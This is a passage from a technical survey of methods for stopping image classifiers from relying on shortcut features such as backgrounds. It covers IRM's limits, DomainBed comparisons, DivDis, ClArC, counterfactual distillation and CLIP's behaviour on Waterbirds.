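$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The derivative is zero if scaling all the outputs up or down slightly would not lower the loss in that environment. For example, suppose the labels are $\pm1$, the loss is half the squared error, and a model outputs $+a$ for one colour and $-a$ for the other. The derivative is then $a(a-\rho_e)$, where $\rho_e$ is the colour's correlation with the label. This correlation is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so only $a=0$ makes both derivatives zero. Shape has a correlation of 0.5 in both, so a model that uses shape instead can avoid the penalty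 by setting $a=0.5$.

On Colored MNIST, the penalised network was 70.8% accurate on the training environments. Its test accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for the network trained on greyscale images.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this comparison favoured IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues used accuracy on the test environment to choose the penalised network's settings, but set ERM's arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 random settings for each method. The penalty still gave much lower test losses than ERM. However, the penalised network with the best objective on the training environments, which a developer without test data might well have picked, had a notably higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero.

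### The number of environments required

Two environments are enough to rule out colour in Colored MNIST, but more complicated shortcuts can require many more, as Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They analyse a setting where the core and shortcut features follow normal distributions whose means have opposite signs for the two classes. The core features' means are the same in every environment, while the shortcut features' means vary. The classifier is trained on unlimited data, and its inputs are a linear mixture of all the features.

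Suppose the shortcut has two features, such as how blue and how bright the background is. For waterbirds, the means of these features are $(2,1)$ in one environment and $(1,2)$ in the other. For landbirds, the signs are reversed, and every feature has a variance of 1. Neither feature has a stable link to the label, but their sum does, because its mean is 3 for waterbirds and $-3$ for landbirds in both environments. The sum therefore meets IRM's condition for an invariant feature. Using it also improves IRM's objective, because it adds information about the label that the core feature lacks. In a new environment where the means for waterbirds are $(-2,-1)$, the sum would point to the wrong class.

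A third training environment with means of $(2,2)$ would rule this out, because the sum's mean there is 4 and no other weighted combination of the two features has the same mean in all three. In general, each new environment removes one such combination. If $E$ is the number of environments and $d_e$ the number of shortcut dimensions, IRM's best solution is the invariant rule if and only if

$$E>d_e,$$

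apart from unusual coincidences in the environments' means. With fewer environments, there can even be a rule that satisfies the constraint, uses only shortcut features and makes fewer errors in training than the invariant rule.

Colored MNIST has one shortcut dimension and two environments, so it meets this requirement, although its features are not normally distributed. A photograph's background can vary in far more ways than most datasets have sites. The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, for instance, had X-rays from three institutions.

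Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct a model with a nonlinear representation to show how the penalty can fail. The model uses only the core features when an input's shortcut features lie near those of a training environment, and uses all the features otherwise. In high dimensions, almost every training example is near enough that the model uses only the core features. With 1,000 shortcut dimensions, the exceptions can be fewer than one in a trillion, so the penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, almost no input is near enough, and the model behaves like one trained with ERM. This proves that such a model can score well on the penalised objective, but not that gradient descent would find it.

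### An error that more environments do not remove

The practical penalty can also accept rules that the original constraint would reject. Kamath and colleagues show this with a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. Shape is right 90% of the time everywhere. Colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the training environments and 10% of the time at test. Let the model's output have size $a$ when shape and colour agree and $b$ when they disagree, with the sign always following shape. If colour is wrong on a share $\beta$ of the examples, the penalty is zero when

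$$(0.9-0.8\beta)a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)b^2=(0.9-\beta)a+(\beta-0.1)b.$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so an equation that holds for two values of $\beta$ holds for all of them. Further environments of this kind therefore add no constraints. One solution always outputs zero, and another, $a=b=0.8$, ignores colour. The rest satisfy $a+b=1.25$. One of these, $a=0.956$ and $b=0.294$, is much more confident when the colour agrees.

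This solution violates the original constraint. When shape indicates $+1$ and colour indicates $-1$, the model outputs 0.294 in both environments, but the correct output, which is the average label, is 0.38 in one and 0.50 in the other. The penalty does not detect this because it only checks whether rescaling all the outputs by a single factor would help.

The table gives the resulting losses, measured as half the squared error.

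| | Colour right 80% | Colour right 75% | Colour right 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a zero penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalised rule does worse than ERM at test only in its confidence. All three rules classify by the sign of shape, so each gets 90% of the test examples right. The failure matters most to someone who uses the model's scores as probabilities or sets a threshold other than zero. It doesn't occur if colour's average error rate across the environments is between 29% and 71%, because the penalty then selects the invariant rule.

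When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these proportions, the penalty was no longer better than ERM, but not clearly worse. The gap predicted by the theory was clearer with a network that processed the digit and the colour separately.

Because of sampling noise, even an invariant feature will have slightly different correlations with the label in two finite samples, so an exact constraint may reject every useful rule. In one calculation, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point. Under the strict version of the penalty, the resulting model then output zero for every input. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but there is no established way to choose it without test data.

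### When IRM has an advantage over ERM

IRM's advantage over ERM depends on how the shortcut became linked to the label. In one case Ahuja analyzes, the core feature doesn't fully determine the label, and the shortcut either depends on the label or shares a hidden cause with it. ERM keeps using the shortcut here even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, IRM gets within about $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the right rule, using a number of examples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is how far the penalty may depart from zero.

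The guarantee requires many environments, as expected from Rosenfeld and colleagues' result. With $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $p$, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to $n^p$. For 100 inputs, that is on the order of 100 environments for a linear model and 10,000 for a quadratic one.

In the other situation, the relation between the whole input and the label never changes, and the shortcut is linked to the label only through how the examples were chosen. IRM and ERM then approach the same rule and need about the same amount of data to do so. With a million candidate models and a 5% chance of failure, IRM's guarantee can require as little as 4% more examples than ERM's.

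Experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images, agreed with this division. Neither method was clearly better when the labels were clean and only the selection of images linked colour to them. IRM did better on the original version and on two others. In one of these, colour mostly indicated whether a label had been flipped. ERM's test error there was 70%, while IRM's was 45%, only slightly better than guessing.

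Waterbirds is closer to the case where IRM has no built-in advantage, because the bird determines every label. IRM also cannot resolve incomplete supervision if the background matches the label on every image in every environment, because the bird and the background are then equally stable.

### DomainBed and later comparisons

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* tested whether methods that compare environments help on ordinary image collections. It introduced DomainBed, a set of standard experiments in which researchers hide one environment, train on the others and measure accuracy on the hidden one. The first version had seven datasets:

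- Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, whose environments differ in the angle of the digits;
- PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which combine images of the same kinds of object from different sources or in different styles;
- Terra Incognita, which consists of camera-trap pictures from different locations.

The researchers compared ERM with eight other algorithms. These were IRM, group DRO with environments as the groups, four methods that make the distribution of internal features similar across environments, a method that blends images from different environments, and one that simulates transfer between environments during training. The researchers tried each algorithm with 20 random combinations of settings for each hidden environment. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

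The researchers used three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. One takes the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. Another leaves out each training environment in turn and takes the settings that do best on average on the one left out. The third uses data from the hidden test environment. They include this rule for comparison but don't consider it a valid benchmark. They argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, because choosing settings requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data.

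Colored MNIST shows how much this assumption matters, because only the test environment reveals that colour has become misleading. A model that uses colour scores better than one that uses shape on held-out images from the training environments. It also scores better when one training environment is left out for validation, because colour still predicts the labels there better than shape does. Since there are only two training environments, leaving one out also means IRM has just one to train on and nothing to compare it with.

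The study found that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the specialised methods. The table compares its ERM results with the best earlier published results, averaged over the hidden environments.

| Dataset | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Part of the gain on PACS and VLCS may come from the larger network, because DomainBed used ResNet-50 and most earlier work on these datasets used ResNet-18. The comparison between algorithms within DomainBed doesn't have this problem. However, the researchers note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment probably changes only the images and not how they map to labels. Ahuja's theory predicts no clear winner in this situation. DomainBed is therefore good evidence that IRM adds little on common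 image benchmarks, but weaker evidence about data where the shortcut carries its own information about the label.

Later comparisons have mostly agreed with DomainBed. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) cites several in which ERM remained competitive when researchers selected models carefully. In one of them, Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 real tabular datasets. Models that used every available variable did better, both on familiar data and in new environments, than models restricted to probable causes of the outcome.

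This is consistent with Li's threshold, since a shortcut does harm in a new environment only if its correlation with the label falls below the core feature's. The tabular results suggest that non-causal variables often remain useful under natural shifts, but do not show that these variables are safe when a correlation might reverse.

### Hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues argue that ERM succeeds because a hidden variable often influences both the inputs and the label, and its distribution differs between environments. The relation between the inputs and the label then differs too, so a model that uses only stable relations may discard information it needs.

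For example, suppose that three hospitals treat patients whose average illness $U$ is 0, 5 and 10. Sicker patients get larger doses of a drug, so the dose is $X=U+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. The drug helps, but illness slows recovery, so recovery is $Y=X-2U$. Within each hospital, each extra unit of the drug improves recovery by one unit. But in the pooled data, the best-fitting line has a slope of about $-0.89$, as if the drug did harm. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

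Reddy and colleagues simulated a case of this kind. A regression on the pooled data learned the reversed relation, and IRM, group DRO and a method that penalises differences between the environments' losses behaved similarly. When the regression was also given summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and quantiles, it learned the relation in the right direction. Adding a measured variable that was informative about the hidden one improved its predictions further. Reddy and colleagues prove that making predictions as informative as possible about the label requires learning relations specific to each environment, and they conclude that invariance is necessary but insufficient.

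The hospital example suggests a limit to this criticism. A hospital's average dose reveals how ill its patients are, so a model can predict recovery with

$$Y=X-2\bar X,$$

where $\bar X$ is the average dose there. This formula is the same in all three hospitals. It would also work in a new one, given a batch of doses but no recovery records, provided that the new hospital sets doses in the same way. If it simply prescribes more of the drug to everyone, the formula will mistake its patients for sicker ones. The result therefore undercuts the search for a constant relation between one patient's features and the label, but the alternative still relies on a constant relation that includes information about the environment.

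How much this matters for a shortcut depends on whether the core feature determines the label. A clear photograph of a bird does, so knowing the environment adds nothing. But if an ambiguous X-ray's appearance is four times as likely with pneumonia as without, the probability of pneumonia is 17% at a hospital where 5% of patients have the disease and 63% at one where 30% do. A model that learned these rates by recognising metal tokens would have no reliable estimate for a new hospital, whereas a model that took the rate as an input could use the new hospital's rate.

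### Guessing the environments

Often nobody has recorded which environment each example came from. Splitting the data at random doesn't help, because both halves then have the same correlations. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it may also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation.

Environment inference uses a biased model to choose the split. The developer first trains an ordinary model, then divides the examples into two parts so that the relationship between the model's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between them. In the simplest version, one part contains the examples the model got right and the other contains those it got wrong. The table shows how the result for 10,000 Colored MNIST training images depends on which feature the first model relies on.

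| First model follows | Part of the data | Images | Shape right | Colour right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Model right | 8,500 | 75% | 100% |
| Colour | Model wrong | 1,500 | 75% | 0% |
| Shape | Model right | 7,500 | 100% | 85% |
| Shape | Model wrong | 2,500 | 0% | 85% |

If the first model predicts from colour, shape is equally reliable in both parts, so IRM can identify it as the stable feature. The two parts differ even more sharply than the real environments do. But if the first model predicts from shape, colour appears to be the stable feature, and IRM would discard shape. The method therefore depends on the first model having learned the shortcut, as Just Train Twice does.

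Lin and colleagues proved in 2022 that a model cannot learn invariance from pooled data without further information, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. To see why, suppose that we pool two environments of equal size, and that the errors from predicting the label by shape are independent of the errors from predicting it by colour.

| | Shape right | Colour right | Both right in the pooled data |
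|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% | 63.75% |
| Case B | 70% and 80% | 85% and 85% | 63.75% |

The other three combinations of right and wrong also have the same frequencies in both cases, so the pooled datasets are statistically identical. But the stable feature is shape in case A and colour in case B. A method that uses only the pooled data can't distinguish the two cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them, however many examples it has.

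A developer could use a record of when or where each image was collected to tell which feature to rely on, if one feature's accuracy changes with the date or place and the other's does not. Without such a record, the developer has to provide the missing information another way, for example by stating that colour is irrelevant.

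## Having a person say which rule was meant

A person who knows which rule was meant can indicate it with anything from a handful of extra labels to thousands of judgements about edited images. The person's easiest task is to choose between rules that a training method has already found.

### Choosing between candidate rules

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes DivDis, a method that trains one network with several output layers, or heads, which share all the earlier layers. Every head must fit the training labels, but the heads must also make different predictions on unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used. A person then labels a few of these images, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right.

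If head $i$ gives the answer $\hat y_i$, the training loss is

$$\sum_i L_{\text{train}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is each head's cross-entropy on the labelled training data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads' answers on the unlabelled images. The third measures how far each head's mix of answers is from an expected mix $p(y)$, usually the class proportions in the training data. Without this term, a head could reduce its mutual information with the other heads to zero by giving every unlabelled image the same answer.

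Suppose the unlabelled images show equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, each equally often on water and on land. Two heads that both use the background have a mutual information of 1 bit. If one uses the bird and the other the background, the mutual information is zero, because knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other. A head that always gives the opposite answer to the background head also has a mutual information of 1 bit with it, since its answers still depend on the background. Penalising agreement instead of mutual information would favour this last pair.

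Someone therefore has to collect images in which the shortcut sometimes fails, even if nobody labels them. If the background matched the bird in every unlabelled image, as in Waterbirds-100%, a head that used the bird and a head that used the background would always agree and incur the full penalty.

To choose a head, Lee and colleagues usually ask for labels on the 16 images where the heads disagree most. If two heads disagree on a two-class problem, one of them must be wrong, so each label helps to choose between them. On the stacked digits and vehicles from Shah and colleagues' experiments, one such label was enough to find the better head, compared with about 32 labels on randomly chosen images. A person can also choose without new labels by comparing the heads' attribution maps on a training image. In the stacked images, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's the vehicle.

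Lee and colleagues tested the method on datasets from which they had removed every training example that contradicted the shortcut. The table shows worst-group accuracy. Random guessing would score 50% on every task except MultiNLI, which has three classes.

| Intended feature and shortcut | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird, background | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
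| CelebA: open mouth, lipstick | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: attractiveness, smile | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 34.0% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy make-up, big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI: relation between sentences, negation words | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did best on five of the six tasks, but on wavy hair it did worse than ERM. The comparison favours DivDis because the other methods had neither the unlabelled images nor the extra labels. Lee and colleagues expected those methods to fail. In a fairer test, ERM and last-layer retraining also had some labelled images from the target setting. DivDis did better with 4 of these labels than either method with 128.

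Choosing between ordinary networks does not work nearly as well. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently on the modified Waterbirds data and picked the better one, its worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that independently trained networks learn the same simple feature.

The gain was small in a medical test. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. Lee and colleagues had also selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which required knowing what the shortcut was and which images contained it.

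### When no head has learned the intended rule

Extra labels can only identify the best of the available heads. Lee and colleagues show this with images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicts the training label perfectly. They trained four heads and then tested how well the best head for each picture could classify images by that picture alone. They compared the results with an upper limit, the performance of a model trained directly on that task.

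| Picture | Best of four heads | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit (MNIST) | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number (SVHN) | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Colour photograph (CIFAR) | 53.4% | 68.7% |

If the photograph was the intended feature, even a perfect choice between the heads would give a classifier that is barely better than guessing.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied when a suitable head appears. They assumed that someone always picks the best one, so their results isolate the first stage. They found that success depends on how often the shortcut is right in the unlabelled data. With balanced classes, if the shortcut is right on a share $r$ of the images in each class, the mutual information between the intended rule and the shortcut rule is

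$$1+r\log_2 r+(1-r)\log_2(1-r)\ \text{bits}.$$

This is zero at $r=50\%$, 0.19 at 75% and 1 at both 0% and 100%. DivDis therefore works best at 50%. D-BAT, a similar method that trains a second model to contradict the first on every unlabelled image, works best when the shortcut is always wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when $r$ was far from a method's best value, and a developer can't measure $r$ without labels.

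More heads did not solve the problem. In one experiment on Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. A small example shows why variety alone guarantees little. Suppose the correct answers for four unlabelled images are 0000. Seven heads could answer

$$0101,\ 0011,\ 0110,\ 1010,\ 1100,\ 1001,\ 1111.$$

Any two of these heads disagree on at least half the images, yet none gets more than two right. A flexible enough network could give any of these sets of answers and still fit its training labels. Benoit and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They conclude that the network also needs a built-in tendency to learn features that generalise, which depends on its architecture and pretraining. Replacing the best pretrained model with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

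The best architecture also depends on the unlabelled images. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a fully connected network and 56.7% with ResNet-18. With the same training data but a different unlabelled set, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. The two architectures learned different shortcuts first, and D-BAT worked only when the unlabelled images contradicted the network's first shortcut.

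### Marking irrelevant regions

A person who can point to the shortcut in an image can provide this information directly. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross and colleagues (2017) add a penalty for sensitivity to regions that someone has marked as irrelevant. Let $A_{id}$ be 1 if pixel $d$ of image $i$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat p_{ik}$ be the model's probability for class $k$. Apart from an ordinary penalty on the weights, the loss is

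$$\sum_i \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\lambda\sum_{i,d}\left(A_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{id}}\sum_k\log\hat p_{ik}\right)^2.$$

The derivative measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. In a two-class linear model with score $s=w\cdot x$, it equals $(1-2\sigma(s))\,w_d$. When the model is confident, $1-2\sigma(s)$ is close to 1 in absolute value, so the penalty acts like a ridge penalty on the marked pixels alone. If the bird and the background both fit every label, the penalty applies only to the background's weights, which favours the bird. The method therefore doesn't need training examples that contradict the shortcut.

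The number of masks a person must draw depends on whether the shortcut is in the same place in every image. One mask may cover a watermark in a fixed corner of every picture, but a background needs a separate mask for each image, or 4,795 for a dataset the size of Waterbirds. Some datasets already include outlines of the objects.

A mask, like an attribution map, marks a location rather than a property, so it can't single out a colour cast that also covers the bird. The derivative describes only very small changes, so a network could have a low penalty on every training image and still change its answer when land replaces water. Swapping the background would reveal this.

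### Naming a concept

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that correct a trained model when someone can identify the images that contain the shortcut. The methods work on the network's internal activations, so they can represent a property that has no particular location, such as a colour cast. Delzer and Bender describe the steps and test two versions.

The developer first collects the activations $a$ at some layer for images of a single class, with $q=1$ for images that contain the shortcut and $q=0$ for the others. One way to find the shortcut's direction is

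$$v=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)}=\bar a_{q=1}-\bar a_{q=0},$$

which is the difference between the two groups' average activations. The developer then rescales $v$ to length one. Using one class matters because most birds on water are waterbirds, so a comparison across both classes would also capture differences between the birds.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) replaces each image's activations with

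$$a'=a-v\,\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big),$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut. Every image then has the same value in the direction $v$, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart. The developer may also need to retrain those layers.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations in place and retrains the model with an added penalty on sensitivity to the direction:

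$$L=L_{\text{train}}+\lambda\,\big(v\cdot\nabla_a[m\cdot f(a)]\big)^2.$$

Here $f(a)$ contains the class scores, and $m$ assigns a weight to each. Setting a class's weight to zero exempts that class, which is useful if a property is a shortcut for one class but a legitimate feature of another. P-ClArC, by contrast, removes the direction for all classes.

Both versions assume that the network represents the shortcut as a single direction roughly perpendicular to the core feature. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.6, projecting out the shortcut also shortens the core signal by 20%. An inaccurate estimate of $v$ can also weaken the core signal.

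ClArC also needs at least one class that includes images both with and without the shortcut. It could correct for a photographer's signature that appears on some waterbirds, even if there were no landbirds with the signature. Waterbirds-100% doesn't meet this requirement because each class has only one kind of background.

### Judging edited images

In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), an image generator edits each picture as little as possible until the classifier's prediction changes. A person then says whether the true class has changed too.

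Suppose the generator turns the water behind a duck into forest and the classifier switches from "waterbird" to "landbird". The person says that the picture still shows a waterbird, so the developer adds it to the training set with that label. If the generator had instead turned the duck into a woodpecker, the person would agree with the classifier and the developer would discard the picture. Retraining on the pictures where the person and the classifier disagree weakens the link between background and label, and the developer can repeat the process.

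CFKD needs no group labels. It measures progress by feedback accuracy, the share of edits on which the person and the classifier agree. According to Delzer and Bender, earlier work showed that CFKD can reduce reliance on a shortcut even when the training data contain no exceptions to it, because the edits create them. However, the generator learns from the same biased data, so it has to produce combinations that are missing from those data.

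Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, automate the editing without a judge. Their method finds regions whose removal pushes the model towards a competing class, fills them with blurred or averaged content and keeps the original label. This could teach a model that relies on the water to recognise the bird, but it might also hide part of the bird from a model that already relies on it and teach that model to use the water. An automatic check is meant to preserve the picture's meaning, but no person says which features count.

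### A comparison on scarce data

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD with group DRO and last-layer retraining in 2026. They used five image datasets.

| Dataset | Intended feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Sex |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
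| Follicles | Cell layers around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the label on 98% of the images in each class, which left two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other 98% to 2%, which left one minority group. Each minority group had 8 training and 2 validation images. Follicles kept its natural imbalance, and its smallest group had 117 of the 1,507 images.

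The researchers trained one ResNet-18 per dataset version, without pretraining, and applied every correction to that model. The table shows test results when the methods that need group labels had the true ones. Each cell gives average group accuracy, which counts the four groups equally, followed by worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. The bottom row averages the nine results.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
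|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
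| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
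| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Its lead in worst-group accuracy was much smaller, at 63.4% against 60.5% for RR-ClArC, and it ranked first on that measure on only four datasets. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging whether an edited tissue image is realistic requires medical expertise.

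CFKD's lead warrants caution, partly because Bender helped devise the method and both researchers had co-authored a later paper on it. They also used a classifier trained on balanced data as the judge instead of a person. This made the experiment reproducible but gave CFKD information from balanced labels that the other methods lacked. A person would have had to judge about 4,000 edited pictures per dataset version, four for each training and validation image.

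The conditions were also unfavourable for the two older methods. Last-layer retraining usually had only 32 images, all already used to train the network. The network often classified them perfectly from the start, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. The method works better with separate images, but setting some aside would have left even fewer to train the original model. The researchers also applied group DRO to models that had already been trained, although it is normally used from the start of training.

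### Inferred group labels and unreliable tuning

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy's clusters. They could get usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. The table again gives average and worst-group accuracy. CFKD's results are unchanged because it doesn't use group labels.

| Dataset | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
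| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

Most scores fell, and RR-ClArC's average on Follicles dropped from 79.8% to 68.8%. Only 20% of the images in one inferred minority group in the Smiling data belonged there. Automatic clustering rarely gave usable results, so even to get these labels the researchers usually had to draw the clusters by hand, and they knew which shortcut they were looking for.

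But some scores rose with the less accurate labels, which suggests that chance played a large part in choosing settings. If a minority group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A model with a true accuracy of 40% on the group has a 16% chance of getting both images right, so if a developer tries 100 such models, about 16 will appear perfect.

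This happened with P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, where it did best on the validation data when applied at the first layer but best on the test data at the sixth. On Follicles, the settings the researchers chose gave a test average of 76.6%, but calculating the direction differently would have given 81.1%. RR-ClArC had the most settings to tune, including a penalty strength between 0.1 and 10 million, and small changes could alter its results drastically. Last-layer retraining and group DRO had fewer settings, so there were fewer chances to pick a model that did well on the validation data by luck. CFKD avoided the problem by using mostly default settings and feedback accuracy, which is reliable only if the judge is.

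### What each input costs and what it can miss

These methods differ in whether they can correct a shortcut that the person has overlooked.

| What the person provides | Work required | If the person overlooks a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between heads | Unlabelled images from the new setting and often 16 labels or fewer | A head may still avoid it, provided that it sometimes fails in the unlabelled images |
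| Marked regions | One mask per image, or one in total if the shortcut never moves | The model can keep using anything outside the masks |
| A named concept | Shortcut labels for images of one class, plus group labels for tuning | The model can keep using any other direction |
| Judgements of edited images | Thousands of judgements and an image generator | An edit may reveal it, provided that the generator changes it and the judge notices |

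Marking or naming one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another. If a photographer's signature and the background both match every label, a model penalized for using the background can still lower its loss by using the signature without penalty. A language model could use a written instruction to ignore the background, but that would also leave the signature available.

Delzer and Bender came across a possible case when they used SpRAy to look for the colour cast in symmetric Camelyon17. SpRAy instead grouped a few images with a black bar across part of the picture. All of these images showed healthy tissue, so the bar could serve as a shortcut too. The ClArC methods targeted only the colour cast, and the test groups separated images only by cancer and hospital. A corrected model could have kept using the bar, and the group accuracies might not have shown it.

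## What a large pretrained model changes

The ResNet-50 networks in the Waterbirds comparisons were pretrained on ImageNet, yet many still relied on the background after ERM training. More recent models train on hundreds of millions of images or more, usually paired with text from the web. A collection that large will include some gulls on grass, but far more near water.

A pretrained model can bring a shortcut from its pretraining data or learn a new one when a developer trains it further on a narrow task. The developer controls the later training but usually can't inspect or change the pretraining data.

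### Backgrounds in CLIP

CLIP is a family of models that pair an image encoder $\phi$ with a text encoder $\psi$. Each encoder produces a list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for a picture and its own caption and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph $x$, the model compares it with one sentence $t_k$ per class, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and picks the closest:

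$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big).$$

This takes no labelled examples of the task, so any shortcut the model uses must come from pretraining.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports Waterbirds results for OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Its worst-group accuracy, 70.1%, was higher than ordinary ERM's 60.0% but lower than the 85.5% of carefully tuned ERM.

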